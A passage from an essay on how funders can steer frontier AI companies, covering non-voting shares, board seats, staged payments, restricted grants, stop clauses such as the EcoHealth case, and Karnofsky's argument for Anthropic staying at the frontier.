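A company can slow the growth of its investors' influence by selling them shares without votes, as Anthropic did with FTX and later Google. But an investor that also supplies the computers, as Google and Amazon do for Anthropic, has influence that doesn't depend on votes. Microsoft held no seat on OpenAI's board when it helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Shares can also pass to new owners, who aren't bound by the original investor's intentions. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic to repay customers, and the largest buyer was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

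### Karnofsky's case for a careful company at the frontier

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and now makes the argument for influence from inside the company. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded that July that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. He considers this one reason to work at Anthropic, since he could not have offered a nonprofit independence.

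He didn't think AI companies were trapped in a race they all wanted to leave, since too many of them don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. He thought those companies would be pleased if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He would welcome the slower pace, but thought the loss of cautious people would make things worse overall.

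He argued that a careful company must be competitive to do some kinds of good, such as working out safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. He compared this with Open Philanthropy's campaign for hens, in which activists persuaded food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies had kept perhaps half or more of those promises, and he considered this the foundation's most successful programme. A few years earlier he had doubted that a company could stay at the frontier and still put safety first. He now thought Anthropic was doing both, but added that this might not last.

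The egg campaign is a poor argument for funding a developer. Open Philanthropy paid activists who pressured food companies from outside, rather than buying shares in those companies, and the activists could protest again when companies broke their promises. The comparison supports paying for campaigners, inspectors and researchers who design cheap safety measures, who could all work with any willing developer.

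Karnofsky's account of the race also looks less certain than it did in 2025. He relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic's rivals don't want to slow down at all, but several have since said that they would if others did. Companies would say this if competition were keeping them from slowing down, though these companies may not mean it. Karnofsky does accept that AI can't become really safe without rules that bind every company.

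### Choosing between the tools

Besides board seats and shares, a funder can attach several kinds of condition to money.

| Condition | When a funder can use it | Who enforces it | A case where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | While the organisation still wants the funder's money or name | The directors, who owe their duty to the organisation and not to the funder | OpenAI's staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision in 2023 |
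| Payment in stages | Before each payment | The funder, by not paying | Musk stopped paying in 2017, and OpenAI later found Microsoft |
| Restricted grant | When the purpose is narrow enough to audit | The funder or an attorney general, in court | Musk had no signed list of terms and sued too late |
| Stop clause | When a measurable event would mark the danger | Whoever measures the event, often the grantee | A virus laboratory's funder learned of a result late |
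| Governance rules in a funding call | Before the organisation has other backers | The funder, while it is still paying | ARIA seems never to have created the organisation its rules were for |

Even if a court enforces the restriction on a grant, the grant may not increase spending on its purpose. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on safety and $90 million on making its AI more capable. A donor gives it $10 million for safety only. The developer can spend the gift as promised and move its own $10 million to capability work, so that the donor has in effect paid for capability. To prevent this, the donor has to require that safety spending rise to $20 million, and then check the whole budget.

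A clause that requires work to stop when a danger appears depends on whoever is watching for that danger. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance continue experiments on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop work on it and report at once. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 report. The NIH also said that the viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. In 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, long after the experiments had ended.

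A funder of AI could avoid part of this problem by having its own evaluator run the test that triggers the clause. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful rival came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to publish this charter. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can always conclude that the condition hasn't been met.

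The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to settle governance before it paid for the work. Its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of about £59 million, looked for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning, and asked bidders to explain how they would govern and secure the organisation as well as what they would research. It appears to have dropped this plan before making the main award, in favour of tools that could work with other developers' models. If so, the governance arrangements were never tested by a disagreement. They would also have suited only a new organisation, since no frontier developer would change its structure for £18 million.

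Open Philanthropy had more leverage in 2017, two years before Microsoft invested. It could have made its grant on the written condition that OpenAI's staff and inventions stay in the nonprofit. Holding back the last $10 million would not have stopped the transfer in 2019, because Microsoft was about to offer a hundred times as much. A legally enforceable promise might have delayed the transfer, or at least forced OpenAI to negotiate with the foundation, as it later had to with two attorneys general. OpenAI might also have refused the grant on those terms, and the foundation would have learned something about OpenAI's plans before paying.
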